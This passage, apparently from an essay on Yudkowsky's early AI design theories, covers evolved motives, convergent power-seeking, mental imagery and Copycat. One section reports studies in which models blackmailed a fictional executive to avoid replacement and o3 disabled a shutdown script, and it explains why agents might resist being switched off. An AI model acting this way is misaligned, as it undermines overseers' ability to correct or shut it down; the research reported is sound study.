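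His list of parts differs from Tooby and Cosmides's. Their mechanisms mostly handle problems in the outside world, such as choosing a mate or catching a cheat, while his five layers do mental work that almost any problem requires. He needed this change because a builder of general AI has no use for a mechanism specialized for choosing mates. The difference also means that evidence for their mechanisms is not automatically evidence for his layers.

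The larger difficulty is applying the argument to machines. Even if human intelligence consists of many parts because evolution works by adding parts, an AI has designers who can plan ahead and change several components at once, so the history of the human brain might not be relevant. Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He expected an AI to develop in the opposite order from our ancestors, who had elaborate brains long before they had general intelligence. An AI could start with all the necessary parts in rough form, work as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and improve from there. He also saw that the failure of AI without a certain part does not prove that the part is necessary. Researchers had failed to build intelligence without senses, but they had also failed to build it without two legs, and this does not show that intelligence requires either.

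So evolution gave him a reason to expect many parts, though he had to argue for each one separately, but no reason to expect that people would have to design them. Engineers have since made language models by applying a fairly simple training rule to an enormous amount of text. The trained models are complex, and may or may not have separable parts, but the instructions for making them are far simpler than he thought possible.

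Yudkowsky himself became dissatisfied with the argument. In a July 2006 mailing-list post, he wrote that he no longer called a process complex unless he could say specifically how it was complex. He had decided that saying "complexity" produces intelligence explains no more than saying magic does. He still called the 2002 theory "a decent hypothesis" about human intelligence. He thought his old insistence that intelligence is rich and deep had been "the right mistake to make at the time", because it led him to study many subjects.

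### Critics of the evolved mind

In his review of the book, also titled *The Adapted Mind*, Sterelny grants that the attempt to apply evolutionary theory to people "cannot be just wrong". The dispute is over how to apply it, and the best-known objection is older than the book. In 1979 Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared some biological traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Setting any round dome on arches creates these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait when some traits are by-products.

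Yudkowsky answers that the spandrels may not have been built for decoration, "but they are still holding the roof up". The triangles do carry the dome's weight down to the piers. His answer is also sensible advice to an engineer, because a part that began as a side effect may have become essential. This is one reason he warns about tidying up the human design. His example is the brain area for recognising faces. Studies of brain damage suggest that it also helps people become expert at telling other similar things apart, though it looks like a peculiarity of a social species that an AI could do without.

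His answer does not help with the question of motives. If ambition, for example, were a by-product of being intelligent and having goals, an AI could develop it even if nobody built it in.

Jerry Fodor raised a different objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Fodor, a philosopher, had argued for modules in perception and language, but he denied that the whole mind could consist of them. When people work out what to believe, anything they know may be relevant. Someone wondering whether a neighbour is away might consider the uncollected post, the date of the school holidays and a remark about Portugal. A module that handles one subject cannot do this. Fodor also asked how a specialized module gets the right problems. A mechanism for catching cheats cannot start work until something has recognised that the situation is a bargain, and whatever does this must deal with situations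 of every kind.

This is a serious problem for a mind made only of mechanisms such as cheat detectors. It is less serious for Yudkowsky's design, because its concepts and thoughts are meant to combine knowledge of any kind. But he could not borrow the solution from evolutionary psychologists. Fodor said they could not explain general intelligence, which was what Yudkowsky wanted to build.

In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller examined the evidence for particular mechanisms, including those for detecting cheaters and for jealousy, and judged it inadequate. He argued that the brain's specialized circuits arise largely during a child's development, when the brain grows too many connections and experience determines which survive. He also thought that different people might have inherited different types of psychology, which selection maintains because each type does well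 when it is uncommon. Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for that kind of selection, but only for differences that depend on one or a few genes.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the web forum Less Wrong, goes further in the same direction. It contrasts the evolved modules of Cosmides and Tooby with the view that people learn nearly all their mental procedures by one general method. As evidence, it cites an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal ferrets. The essay also cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in "visual" areas of the brain.

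These results are strong evidence against the idea that genes lay down a detailed program for each area of the cortex, but they don't rule out inborn structure. According to the essay, the same areas appear in the same places in nearly everyone, and the machinery of learning and reward is innate. That exception matters because reward is closely tied to what people want. Someone could believe that people learn nearly all their skills but get their basic motives from natural selection.

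### Why an AI would not hit back

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky illustrates his claim about motives with a punch on the nose. A person who is punched gets a rush of adrenaline and makes fists before there is time to think. A young AI would notice that a fist had hit its nose and might decide not to stand there again. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the person had meant to hit it, that the two of them were opponents, as in a game of chess, and that hitting back might make other people less likely to attack. Humans can skip this reasoning because their ancestors evolved the response.

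He also gives a less violent example, in which someone who hates machines removes a gigabyte of memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI can see that it will now predict traffic jams less well. It has no particular reason to think that anyone has attacked *it*, because it has no built-in habit of dividing the world into itself and everything else.

One can spell out the general argument like this:

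1. Selfishness, resentment and the love of status are complex adaptations in human beings.
2. A complex adaptation appears only if selection builds it up over many generations or a designer puts it in.
3. The makers of an AI can avoid doing either.
4. So they can make an AI that has none of these motives.

For the first step, he tells stories about ancestral life in which tribal politics, over millions of years, helped to decide who got food and mates. People therefore evolved to resent low status and to want the chief's place. They also evolved to deceive themselves about it, because a candidate for chief who sincerely overrates himself makes better promises than a realist and is harder to catch out than a liar. For the second step, he writes that complex adaptations "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code". He concludes that self-centredness is "something that's added to a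 mind, not something that's taken away". An unselfish AI would therefore have no temptation to resist, unlike a saint, who has to suppress it.

The argument also depends on Tooby and Cosmides's claim that people are "adaptation-executers" and do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Someone who salts an egg is following a taste that was useful to human ancestors, not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, people want revenge for its own sake, even when it does them more harm than good. An AI might retaliate if that served one of its goals, but it would stop as soon as retaliation no longer did.

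Yudkowsky often met the objection that an AI would find such habits useful and turn them into instincts. He replied that people need instincts because their neurons are slow. A computer can decide each time whether to retaliate, in about a millisecond, while an instinct would sometimes make it retaliate when it should not. Another objection was that engineers might have to evolve an AI. He answered that evolution would produce such habits only if the selection closely resembled human selection. Self-serving beliefs, for example, would evolve only among creatures that compete, lie and have faces that reveal their lies.

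The argument is a strong reply to films in which robots rebel, and it corrects the mistaken assumption that a mind must want what human minds want. Its first step is the weakest, because nobody has identified the genes for resentment, and the stories about tribal chiefs are the kind Gould and Lewontin complained of, plausible but very hard to test. Still, even if every story is wrong, there is no obvious reason why a traffic-control program would want revenge.

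### Power without a love of power

An AI may have other reasons to want power, and *Creating Friendly AI* already gives some of them. Yudkowsky points out that any intelligent agent living among rough equals has reason to form alliances, whether it wants to help people, exterminate them or build a cheesecake 200 feet high. He calls this a "convergent subgoal", meaning that agents with different final goals adopt it for different reasons. He also mentions a sceptic's story about an AI that kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into a computer to try to prove a mathematical conjecture.

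Steve Omohundro made this into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. The cheesecake builder has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't build a cheesecake while it is off. It has this reason even though it did not evolve by natural selection, has no fear of death or ambition, and was not programmed to seek power.

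This argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it makes the conclusion much less reassuring. An AI may lack every human motive and still behave in the way people feared. Yudkowsky never denied this, and wrote that an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would simply not make speeches about it. His solution was that subgoals take their force from the goal above them, so an AI that really wanted to be good to people would see no point in seizing power in ways that hurt them. This solution depends entirely on giving the AI the right goal and keeping it there, as he admitted: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

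An AI's lack of human instincts can even make matters worse. In humans, other instincts, such as shame and affection, limit selfishness. Yudkowsky warned that an AI whose only goal was its own welfare would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. An AI that sought power only as a means to its goal would also lack these limits, except where the goal supplied them.

The argument from means applies only to systems that pursue a goal over time and plan how to reach it. Power would be of little use, for example, to a program that only translates sentences.

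### Models trained on human writing

Language models create a different problem, because human behaviour can get into them without selection or deliberate design. Their makers train them to predict text written by people, who are often selfish, resentful and afraid of dying. To predict what an angry character will say next, a model has to capture something of how anger works. Training adjusts the model's parameters until they reproduce the pattern, without anyone writing anger into the source code.

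Yudkowsky came close to seeing this. He assumed that an AI would read much of the internet and meet thousands or millions of examples of people hitting back, but he thought of these as facts it would learn about people. In a footnote, he called it a genuine possibility that a "fairly stupid AI" would retrieve the idea of punching back from human literature. He added that such an AI might equally try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and complain that the attacker did not love it any more. He treated this as a curiosity, but it is a central risk for a system that learns only from human literature.

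Yudkowsky later gave more weight to culture. In 2006 he estimated that evolution can add only about one bit of information to the genome in each generation, and he thought it plausible that people get much of their mental software from one another. He still believed that the inborn machinery mattered more. A person who is told to try to disprove their own theories may learn something important, but carving the same words on a rock has no such effect. A neural network in training differs from the rock because training on the words changes its machinery.

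A novelist can describe a murderer's motive without acting on it, but experiments from 2025 suggest that describing a motive and acting on it are not always separate in language models. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted towards the essay, and shifted more when the instructions gave it an apparent choice of which side to write on. People do the same, and psychologists often attribute this to a wish to see oneself as consistent. OpenAI seems unlikely to have designed this on purpose.

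*Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, tested something closer to self-preservation. Researchers at Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies control of the email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models often tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

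On its own, this result fits either explanation. The model might have been copying how characters in stories behave when threatened, or it might have reasoned that it could not finish its work if it was switched off. One variation helps to tell these apart. The researchers added a statement that the replacement would pursue the same goal, which should remove most of the practical reason for resisting. Most models then blackmailed less often, but many still did it. The drop suggests that reasoning about means played some part. The remaining blackmail looks more like behavior picked up from people, though a model might also have guessed that it was in a story and written what would obviously come next.

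Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, found another possible cause. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of 100 early trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script to keep working. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles to finish a task. Such training would be a kind of selection for solving problems, without the tribal politics that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

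The second step of his argument therefore fails for language models. A humanlike motive, or at least behaviour that looks like one, can come from the training text or from rewards intended for something else. In 2001 he expected an AI's makers to get an unselfish system by leaving selfishness out. The makers of a language model cannot do this without discarding most of what people have written, so they have to train the model to behave differently and then test whether the training worked.

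## Mental imagery and the case for giving an AI senses

Yudkowsky thought that an AI would need senses for thinking as well as for finding out about the world. He reasoned that people solve many problems by picturing them, using the same parts of the brain that they see with, so the sensory modalities in his design also had to run in reverse to produce mental images. Psychologists had been arguing for about thirty years over whether the brain produces mental images this way.

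### Pictures or descriptions

Many people say that to recall how many windows their home has, they picture each room and count. Both sides of the debate over mental imagery accepted such reports but disagreed about what the brain was doing. Stephen Kosslyn, an American psychologist, held that a mental image depicts its object, with the parts of the image laid out across the brain's visual areas roughly as the object's parts are laid out in space. Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, held that the brain stores a description, more like the sentence "the lamp is left of the door", and that the feeling of looking at a picture plays no part in finding the answer.

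Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published the best-known experiment on mental imagery in 1971. They showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two had the same shape or were mirror images. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, by about a second for every 60 degrees. The obvious explanation is that people turned an image of one object at a steady speed until it matched the other. If they had used a description that included the angle instead, changing it from 20 to 160 degrees need not have taken longer than changing it from 20 to 40.

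Pylyshyn replied that such timings might come from what people know about objects. People know that a real object takes longer to turn further, so they may unknowingly imitate the delay when they imagine turning one. This reply works best for experiments in which people are told to imagine a movement. Shepard and Metzler had asked only whether the shapes matched, so it explains their results less well.

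A better test would use an effect volunteers had never heard of. In the McCollough effect, a person looks for some time at green horizontal bars alternating with red vertical ones. Afterwards, the white parts of a black-and-white pattern look reddish if its bars are horizontal and greenish if vertical. In 1977 Ronald Finke and Marty Schmidt reported a weaker form of the effect in people who had only imagined the bars. Yudkowsky cites this result against Pylyshyn, because typical volunteers would not know which colours to expect and so could not fake them. Other psychologists later questioned whether imagination had caused the effect.

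Kosslyn and his colleagues looked for mental images in the brain. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, is a rough map of the visual field, with the centre of the field at the back of the head. In a 1993 study, people lay in a scanner that measured blood flow and imagined letters with their eyes closed. Small letters produced more activity at the back of the visual cortex and large letters produced more activity further forward, as they would if the person were seeing them. It is hard to see why a mental description of a letter would shift the activity in this way. However, the scan could not show whether the activity helped people think or was only a by-product.

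In 2024, Varun Wadia, Ueli Rutishauser, Doris Tsao and colleagues reported recordings of single neurons in people who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, an area that helps people recognise objects. The researchers first worked out which visual features each neuron responded to. When the patients then imagined objects, about 40 per cent of the neurons with a clear code for features followed the same code as when the patients saw objects. This is good evidence that imagining uses some of the same brain processes as seeing, although it doesn't settle whether mental images are laid out like pictures.

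### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

A separate argument for senses concerns meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine. In the kind of AI he had in mind, a program combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A person can read the tokens as statements about horses, but this doesn't show that the program understands them, any more than a book about horses understands its own text.

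Harnad's example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one unknown word and find only more unknown words. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless. Code-breakers have deciphered ancient languages with little more information, because they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. He thinks the task would be impossible for someone who had no first language and had to start with the dictionary, and he argues that a machine made only of symbols is in this position.

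Connecting a camera to the finished program would leave most of the problem unsolved, because the program would still have to pick out the things in the image that its symbols stand for. Harnad proposed building upwards from the senses. The system would first keep copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors, so that it could judge how alike two horses are. It could not identify a horse from these copies alone, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. It would also need to learn which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" would then name whatever had those features. Once the system had "horse" and "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from a definition.

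Harnad thought that neural networks might learn the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's argument from the philosopher John Searle's better-known Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle meant his conclusion to cover neural networks too, while Harnad's problem arises only for systems of symbols. Language models learn from text but are neural networks, so the difference matters for them.

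Yudkowsky adopted the dictionary example but disliked the word "grounding", which he thought encouraged engineers to build a semantic network first and attach senses to it later. He preferred to ask what concepts are made of, given that people can use them both to recognise a butterfly and to imagine one. Harnad's features could be used only for recognition. While editing a draft, Yudkowsky found that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had already proposed in 1999 that concepts come from perception and combine into complex mental images. He gave Barsalou full credit for publishing the idea first and called it one of the main foundations of his own theory.

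### The triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky explains his design by asking readers to close their eyes and immediately visualise a triangular light bulb. When he first tried this, he saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. Other people might see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He estimates that the process took him less than a second, and he breaks it into stages.

The first is to decide what "triangular" should change. The triangle he usually pictures has a colour and a line width as well as a shape, but only its shape affected the bulb. He did not notice himself choosing shape. He guesses that his past uses of the word had already marked shape as the part that mattered.

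He then noticed a brief conflict, because a triangle is flat and a light bulb is not. The triangle became a pyramid, apparently at once. Perhaps his mind tried several shapes related to triangles at the same time and kept the best fit, but he says he cannot rule out a more creative process.

With the pyramid complete, he noticed another conflict. A pyramid has sharp edges, and sharp glass cuts people. The phrase "triangular light bulb" doesn't mention glass, so that detail must have carried over from the ordinary bulb. He did not think he had reasoned his way to the danger, because there was too little time. If the system that spots sharp glass in a real scene also responds to imagined scenes, it could have detected the danger in one step. His mind then rounded the edges, and the image stopped changing.

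Yudkowsky says that the exercise introduces his theory but is not evidence for it. He is right, since he saw only the conflicts and had to guess at everything between them. The exercise is more useful as a list of what a machine would have to do. A program that stored "triangular" and "light bulb" as two tokens could link them, but it would have no image in which to detect sharp edges.

### Perception in reverse

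To make such an image, a sensory modality would need what Yudkowsky calls feature controllers. A feature detector uses simple features to identify a more complex one, such as a corner where two edges meet. A feature controller works in the opposite direction, so given a pyramid, it would set the faces and corners, and lower-level controllers would set the edges and shading. The system would check for conflicts at each layer before moving to the next, so it could turn the triangle into a pyramid without first drawing every detail of a flat bulb.

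A concept would work with both detectors and controllers. In the simplest example, the concept "red" consists of a central point in a space of colours and a measure of how far a colour may lie from it. To recognise red, the system compares the detected colour with this point. To imagine something red, it sends the central point to the controller for colour.

Someone who imagines a red lemon still sees a lemon, with its curved surface and dimpled skin, not a flat red patch with a lemon's outline. Yudkowsky points out that an engineer could easily train a neural network to detect red, but the network might well give the flat patch a higher score than the lemon. He suggests that the concept of red changes the colour of the lemon's surface as a whole, and that the change then spreads down to the details along with the shading and texture. He wants a single form of concept that can recognise things,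 alter images, combine with other concepts and be learned from experience. He calls finding one the fundamental challenge, and the paper does not solve it.

Yudkowsky separates this design from what neuroscientists had established. They agreed that vision extracts features in layers, and they knew that many nerve fibres run back from later layers to earlier ones. In the cat, about a million fibres carry signals to the visual cortex from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between it and the eye, and about ten million run back. Neuroscientists had not agreed on an explanation for the return fibres. Kosslyn had suggested that similar connections within the cortex help to produce mental images, and Yudkowsky went further by supposing that every local detector is also a controller. He writes that feature controllers were consistent with existing theory but not part of it, whereas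 his own theory required them. He doubted that they extended to the retina.

The 2024 recordings fit his guess fairly well, since the same neurons took part in both seeing and imagining. But the recordings do not show that these neurons control simpler ones, which his design requires.

### Billiard balls, Go and program code

Yudkowsky proposed putting a first AI in small virtual worlds and giving it senses to match, instead of copying human vision. Scientists did not understand human vision well enough, and a blind copy might leave out the feature controllers, since nobody had shown that they existed. His suggestions, in order of difficulty, were senses for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a Go board of 100 by 100 points (the usual board is 19 by 19), and program code.

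These senses would be simpler than human ones in two ways. First, Yudkowsky's AI would receive accurate data about the balls or stones directly, whereas the eye receives only light, and much of human vision consists of reconstructing objects from it. He argued that if programmers blurred the data and then wrote software to unblur it, the software would only undo the blurring. Second, he wanted the same resolution everywhere. The human eye sees sharply only near the centre of its field, and the visual cortex would need 10,000 times as many cells to see as sharply everywhere. The human design saves cells, but an object's pattern in the brain changes completely as the object moves across the field, and programmers would struggle to keep track of those changes.

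He admitted that skipping the work of reconstruction was a dangerous step away from biology. It is dangerous because much of the intelligence may come from that work. A child has to discover that the world contains lasting objects, while an AI with a billiard-ball sense would start with a list of them.

Yudkowsky had earlier thought an AI could manage without any of these worlds. In July 1999 a correspondent objected that a program whose only environment was its own code would have no way to judge an improvement. Yudkowsky replied that improving code consists of many different smaller problems, which would provide enough variety. He said other environments would supply useful analogies but were "not necessary". By 2002 he was recommending virtual worlds for the AI's first lessons.

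### What a sense should keep constant

Yudkowsky's rule for designing a sense is that it should capture invariants, meaning things that stay the same while the raw input changes. If someone tilts a chess pawn, the light from it reaches different cells in the retina, yet the viewer sees the same pawn at a new angle. He took the rule from Shepard's paper on colour in *The Adapted Mind*.

Shepard asked why people have three kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to colour, rather than two or four. The light that reaches the eye from an object depends on both the object's surface and the light falling on it. A reddish surface might reflect 80 per cent of red light and 40 per cent of blue. In bluish light, with 50 units of red and 100 of blue, it sends 40 units of each to the eye. A bluish surface that reflects 40 per cent of red and 80 per cent of blue sends the same amounts in reddish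 light, with 100 units of red and 50 of blue. To see that the first surface is reddish, the visual system has to allow for the lighting.

One might expect the eye to have as many kinds of cone as it needs to tell all natural surfaces apart. Measurements suggest that these surfaces vary in five to seven independent ways, so three kinds are too few, and some surfaces that look the same colour reflect light differently. Natural daylight varies in only three ways. An analysis of 622 measurements, made in different weather and at different times of day, found that it varies

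- from light to dark;
- from yellow to blue, as an object moves from direct sunlight into shade lit by the sky;
- from red to green, depending on the height of the sun and the water vapour in the air.

Shepard concluded that a visual system needs three kinds of cone to correct for changes in daylight, so that a fruit looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky drew the lesson that a sense should let its owner recognise the same thing again, and need not record every difference in the world.

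The lesson is sound, but Shepard's explanation of the number three is less secure than Yudkowsky makes it seem. Most mammals have two kinds of cone and many birds have four, though they all live under the same sun. Birds also see ultraviolet light, which may account for some of the difference, but that doesn't explain why dogs have two kinds of cone rather than three.

Yudkowsky's test case for a code sense was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can calculate a number in the sequence by calling itself to find the previous two, while another can start at the beginning and keep adding. He wanted a code sense to perceive these as the same piece of code, just as a person sees the same pawn from two angles. He also warned that a sense that handled every possible program equally well would probably be a mistake. Human vision works on ordinary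 scenes, not random dots, and a code sense should likewise suit the programs that people or AIs write.

The example shows how hard it is to choose the right invariant. In Marr's terms, the two programs compute the same thing by different procedures. To find the thirtieth number, the simplest version of the first program makes about 2.7 million calls to itself, while the second does about thirty additions. An AI trying to make itself faster needs to notice this difference as much as the similarity.

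Yudkowsky compared human programmers to painters without a visual cortex, and expected that an AI with a code sense might program better than people before it matched them in general ability. Language models have since become very good programmers, though nobody designed a code sense for them. They learned from large amounts of code, the same way they learned from other text.

### Webmind's data feeds

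Goertzel agreed that an AI should have senses suited to its own world, but for him that world was the internet. In the late 1990s he was writing a book about Webmind with his father, Ted Goertzel, a sociologist. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, a chapter from the unpublished manuscript, describes the program's senses: "It doesn't have eyes, it has datafeeds." Webmind would exist among other software as people exist among other living things.

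Using internet data feeds as senses was more practical than using a simulated world of billiard balls, because the internet already existed and somebody would have had to program the simulation. It also gave Webmind something useful to do for customers. But most of the data in a feed consists of words and numbers that people have already chosen to represent something. By Harnad's argument, a program that received only news stories and share prices would be learning from a very large dictionary. Yudkowsky would have counted a feed as a sense only if the program extracted layers of features from it, and he would also have wanted the program to imagine new input.

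### Thinking without pictures

Yudkowsky admitted that the failure of AI without senses proved little. His argument for giving an AI senses was instead that they supply the experience from which a mind learns its concepts and provide a place to try things out in imagination.

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people report no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) reviews studies in which people with aphantasia did almost as well as others on tasks that psychologists had designed to require imagery. They tended to say they had used words instead. This would be surprising if thinking about shapes required conscious mental images.

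This account can still be reconciled with aphantasia. People who have it might have images that they are not conscious of. Or they might be unable to picture what things look like but still able to imagine where things are and how they move. Yudkowsky's example of one traveller overtaking another on a road requires only this spatial imagery. And since people with aphantasia can see, we can't learn from them whether a mind could learn its concepts without senses.

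Language models are a more direct test. McCarty and Morales gave them a task that Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah had devised in 1989. In a typical item, the subject imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales added 48 new items to 12 old ones, so that the models could not have read all the answers, and gave recorded instructions to 100 people. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it fitted a drawing of the finished shape.

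People averaged 2.85, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.35, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. GPT-5 dropped to 2.04 when the researchers limited it to minimal reasoning, so much of its score probably came from reasoning in words. OpenAI's o3 did worse when it had to generate a picture at each step, falling from 3.13 to 2.77. One of the 100 people had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images but came fifth.

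These results are strong evidence against the claim that such tasks require pictures. They are weaker evidence that a mind can learn about shape from text alone, because the companies had also trained the most successful models on images. The text-only model Qwen 3 scored lowest, at 1.58. A version that also takes images scored 1.99, but that gap could be due to chance. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports a clearer difference, with models trained on images consistently doing better than text-only models on complex spatial problems posed in words. This supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's view, in which sight improves thinking even when there is nothing to look at.

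Models did much worse when a problem came as a picture. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested them on puzzles such as Rush Hour, where the player moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. No model did better than chance on images of the hardest puzzles, while people solved more than 60 per cent. Yet when the researchers gave the position and direction of each car in numbers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 could calculate solutions and did as well as people who had seen the picture. The human group was only five doctoral students, two of whom were among the researchers, but the models' improvement is still striking.

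Some of the models could also generate images while they reasoned, but this gave no consistent benefit. The models made mistakes in their drawings, and on most tasks they gained little even when the researchers supplied correct ones. On Rush Hour, the puzzles a model solved in images were largely different from those it solved in words. Yudkowsky wanted something similar, but his design called for the same concepts to recognise an image and to alter it, and in these models the two abilities were only loosely connected. Their failure therefore does not refute his design, which nobody has built.

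In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tried to supply the missing imagery with an external program. They used a task like Shepard and Metzler's, in which one of three stacks of cubes cannot be a rotated version of the original. GPT-5.2 alone got 50 per cent right, while people got about 79 per cent and guessing would get 33 per cent. With a program that could rotate the stacks and show it the results, it scored between 50 and 62.5 per cent over ten runs. It used the program to view the stacks from various sides and then reasoned about them in words, but it never turned one stack until it matched another. When a reset command lined up the matching stacks exactly, it scored as high as 97.5 per cent, so it could compare the pictures once they were lined up but failed to use rotation to line them up itself.

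Some failures of this kind don't show that a model lacks imagery. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) describes a spatial test in words on which the performance of all thirteen models collapsed at the same level of difficulty. In a small pilot study, people who had only the text scored zero at that level in all eight languages, probably because nobody can hold so much of a scene in mind from words alone.

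The models in these experiments date mostly from 2025, and their scores will soon be out of date. The experiments have already shown that a system can solve hard spatial problems without doing it in the way Yudkowsky thought essential, but not that intelligence can do without senses altogether. Nearly all the text about shape and colour that a language model is trained on comes from people who could see, touch or hear, and who had already connected the words to the world.

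## Hofstadter's Copycat and the idea of fluid concepts

Yudkowsky's design needed concepts that a mind could apply to unfamiliar things, but he had not worked out what form they should take. The program Copycat, which was on his 1998 list of earlier work, had such concepts, though only for strings of letters. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, began the project in 1983, and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell developed the program.

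### Puzzles about strings of letters

If *abc* changes to *abd*, how would *ijk* change in the same way? Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they see the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer *ijd* would also fit, if the rule is that the last letter becomes a *d*. Few people give that answer, and *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) reports that even those who do find it less convincing than *ijl*.

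In a harder puzzle, *aabc* changes to *aabd*, and solvers must change *ijkk* in the same way. Applying the rule letter by letter gives *ijkl*, which most people think crude because it splits the pair of *k*s. Many prefer *ijll*, which treats the pair as a unit. Some go further and match the *aa* at the start of *aabc* with the *kk* at the end of *ijkk*. They then read *ijkk* from right to left, so the *i* corresponds to the *c* and the letters run backward through the alphabet. They therefore replace the *i* with the letter before it, which gives *hjkk*.

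Hofstadter and Mitchell call the replacement of one concept by a related one a slippage. In the answer *ijll*, "letter" slips to "group of letters". In the answer *hjkk*, "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". Concepts that can slip this way are fluid, but a slippage needs a reason. In the simple puzzle, *ijk* has no doubled letters to suggest reading it backwards, so nobody does, and *hjk* would be a bizarre answer.

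Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell chose letters so that they could study slippage without giving a program knowledge of the world. The relation between one letter and the next stands for any relation, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a run such as *abc* stands for a family or a workplace. Copycat has no information about words or the shapes and sounds of letters, and it cannot use arithmetical facts, such as that *t* comes eleven places after *i*.

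### Inside the program

The Slipnet is Copycat's permanent store of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link is, the more likely the program is to let one concept stand in for the other (a "slippage"). A concept can also label links, as "opposite" labels the link between "left" and "right" and the one between "successor" and "predecessor". When the program finds a pair of opposites in a puzzle, "opposite" becomes more active and all the links with that label shrink, so one slippage makes related slippages easier.

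Each concept also has a fixed "depth", which Hofstadter and Mitchell set by hand according to how hard it is to see the concept directly in a string. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter *a*. Deep concepts stay active longer and slip less easily. Hofstadter and Mitchell reasoned that a good analogy usually preserves deep features and changes superficial ones.

The Workspace contains the strings and everything the program has built on them. It resembles the blackboard in Hearsay II, the speech program that partly inspired Copycat. At the start, the Workspace holds only the letters, with labels for those at the ends. The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges between corresponding parts of different strings. A bridge between *aa* and *kk* would record that both are doubled letters, and that one is leftmost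 and the other rightmost.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all of this work. Some only look for possibilities and estimate how promising they are, while others build or destroy structures. One codelet might propose a bond between two *r*s, another might check how well it fits with existing bonds, and a third might build it. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, and the program picks the next one at random, weighted by urgency. Active concepts in the Slipnet add codelets of their own, so finding one successor relation leads the program to look for more. Mitchell later compared the program with the immune system and insect colonies, in which many simple agents produce coordinated behaviour without central control.

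Hearsay II always ran the action with the highest estimated priority. Copycat uses a lottery so that less urgent possibilities also get some attention. Suppose one codelet has an urgency of 50, and fifty others, all following up a second idea, have an urgency of 1 each. Under strict priority, the urgent codelet would always go first, and if it kept adding equally urgent successors, the other fifty would never run. In the lottery, the two ideas are equally likely to get the next turn.

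A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as the program builds structures that fit together. If the program rates one object as twice as important as another, a codelet at a middling temperature is twice as likely to choose it. At a high temperature the codelet is almost equally likely to choose either object, and at a low one it is far more than twice as likely to choose the more important one. The search is therefore broad at first and narrows as evidence builds up. Hofstadter and Mitchell realised only later that the final temperature also roughly measures how good an answer is, with lower being better.

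Hofstadter calls the result a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many possibilities at once, but in stages. The first test of an idea takes little computation, so the program can apply it even to unlikely ideas. Ideas that pass get a test that takes more computation, and only the few that pass every stage lead to new structures.

A made-up example shows how much this can save. Suppose that there are 1,000 ideas and that examining one fully costs 100 units of computing. Examining them all would cost 100,000 units. If a test costing 1 unit cuts the ideas to 50, and another costing 10 units cuts them to 5, the total is

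1,000 × 1 + 50 × 10 + 5 × 100 = 2,000 units.

A quick test may reject the right idea. Copycat reduces this risk by continually adding new codelets and choosing among them partly by chance, so an idea that fails once may be tried again.

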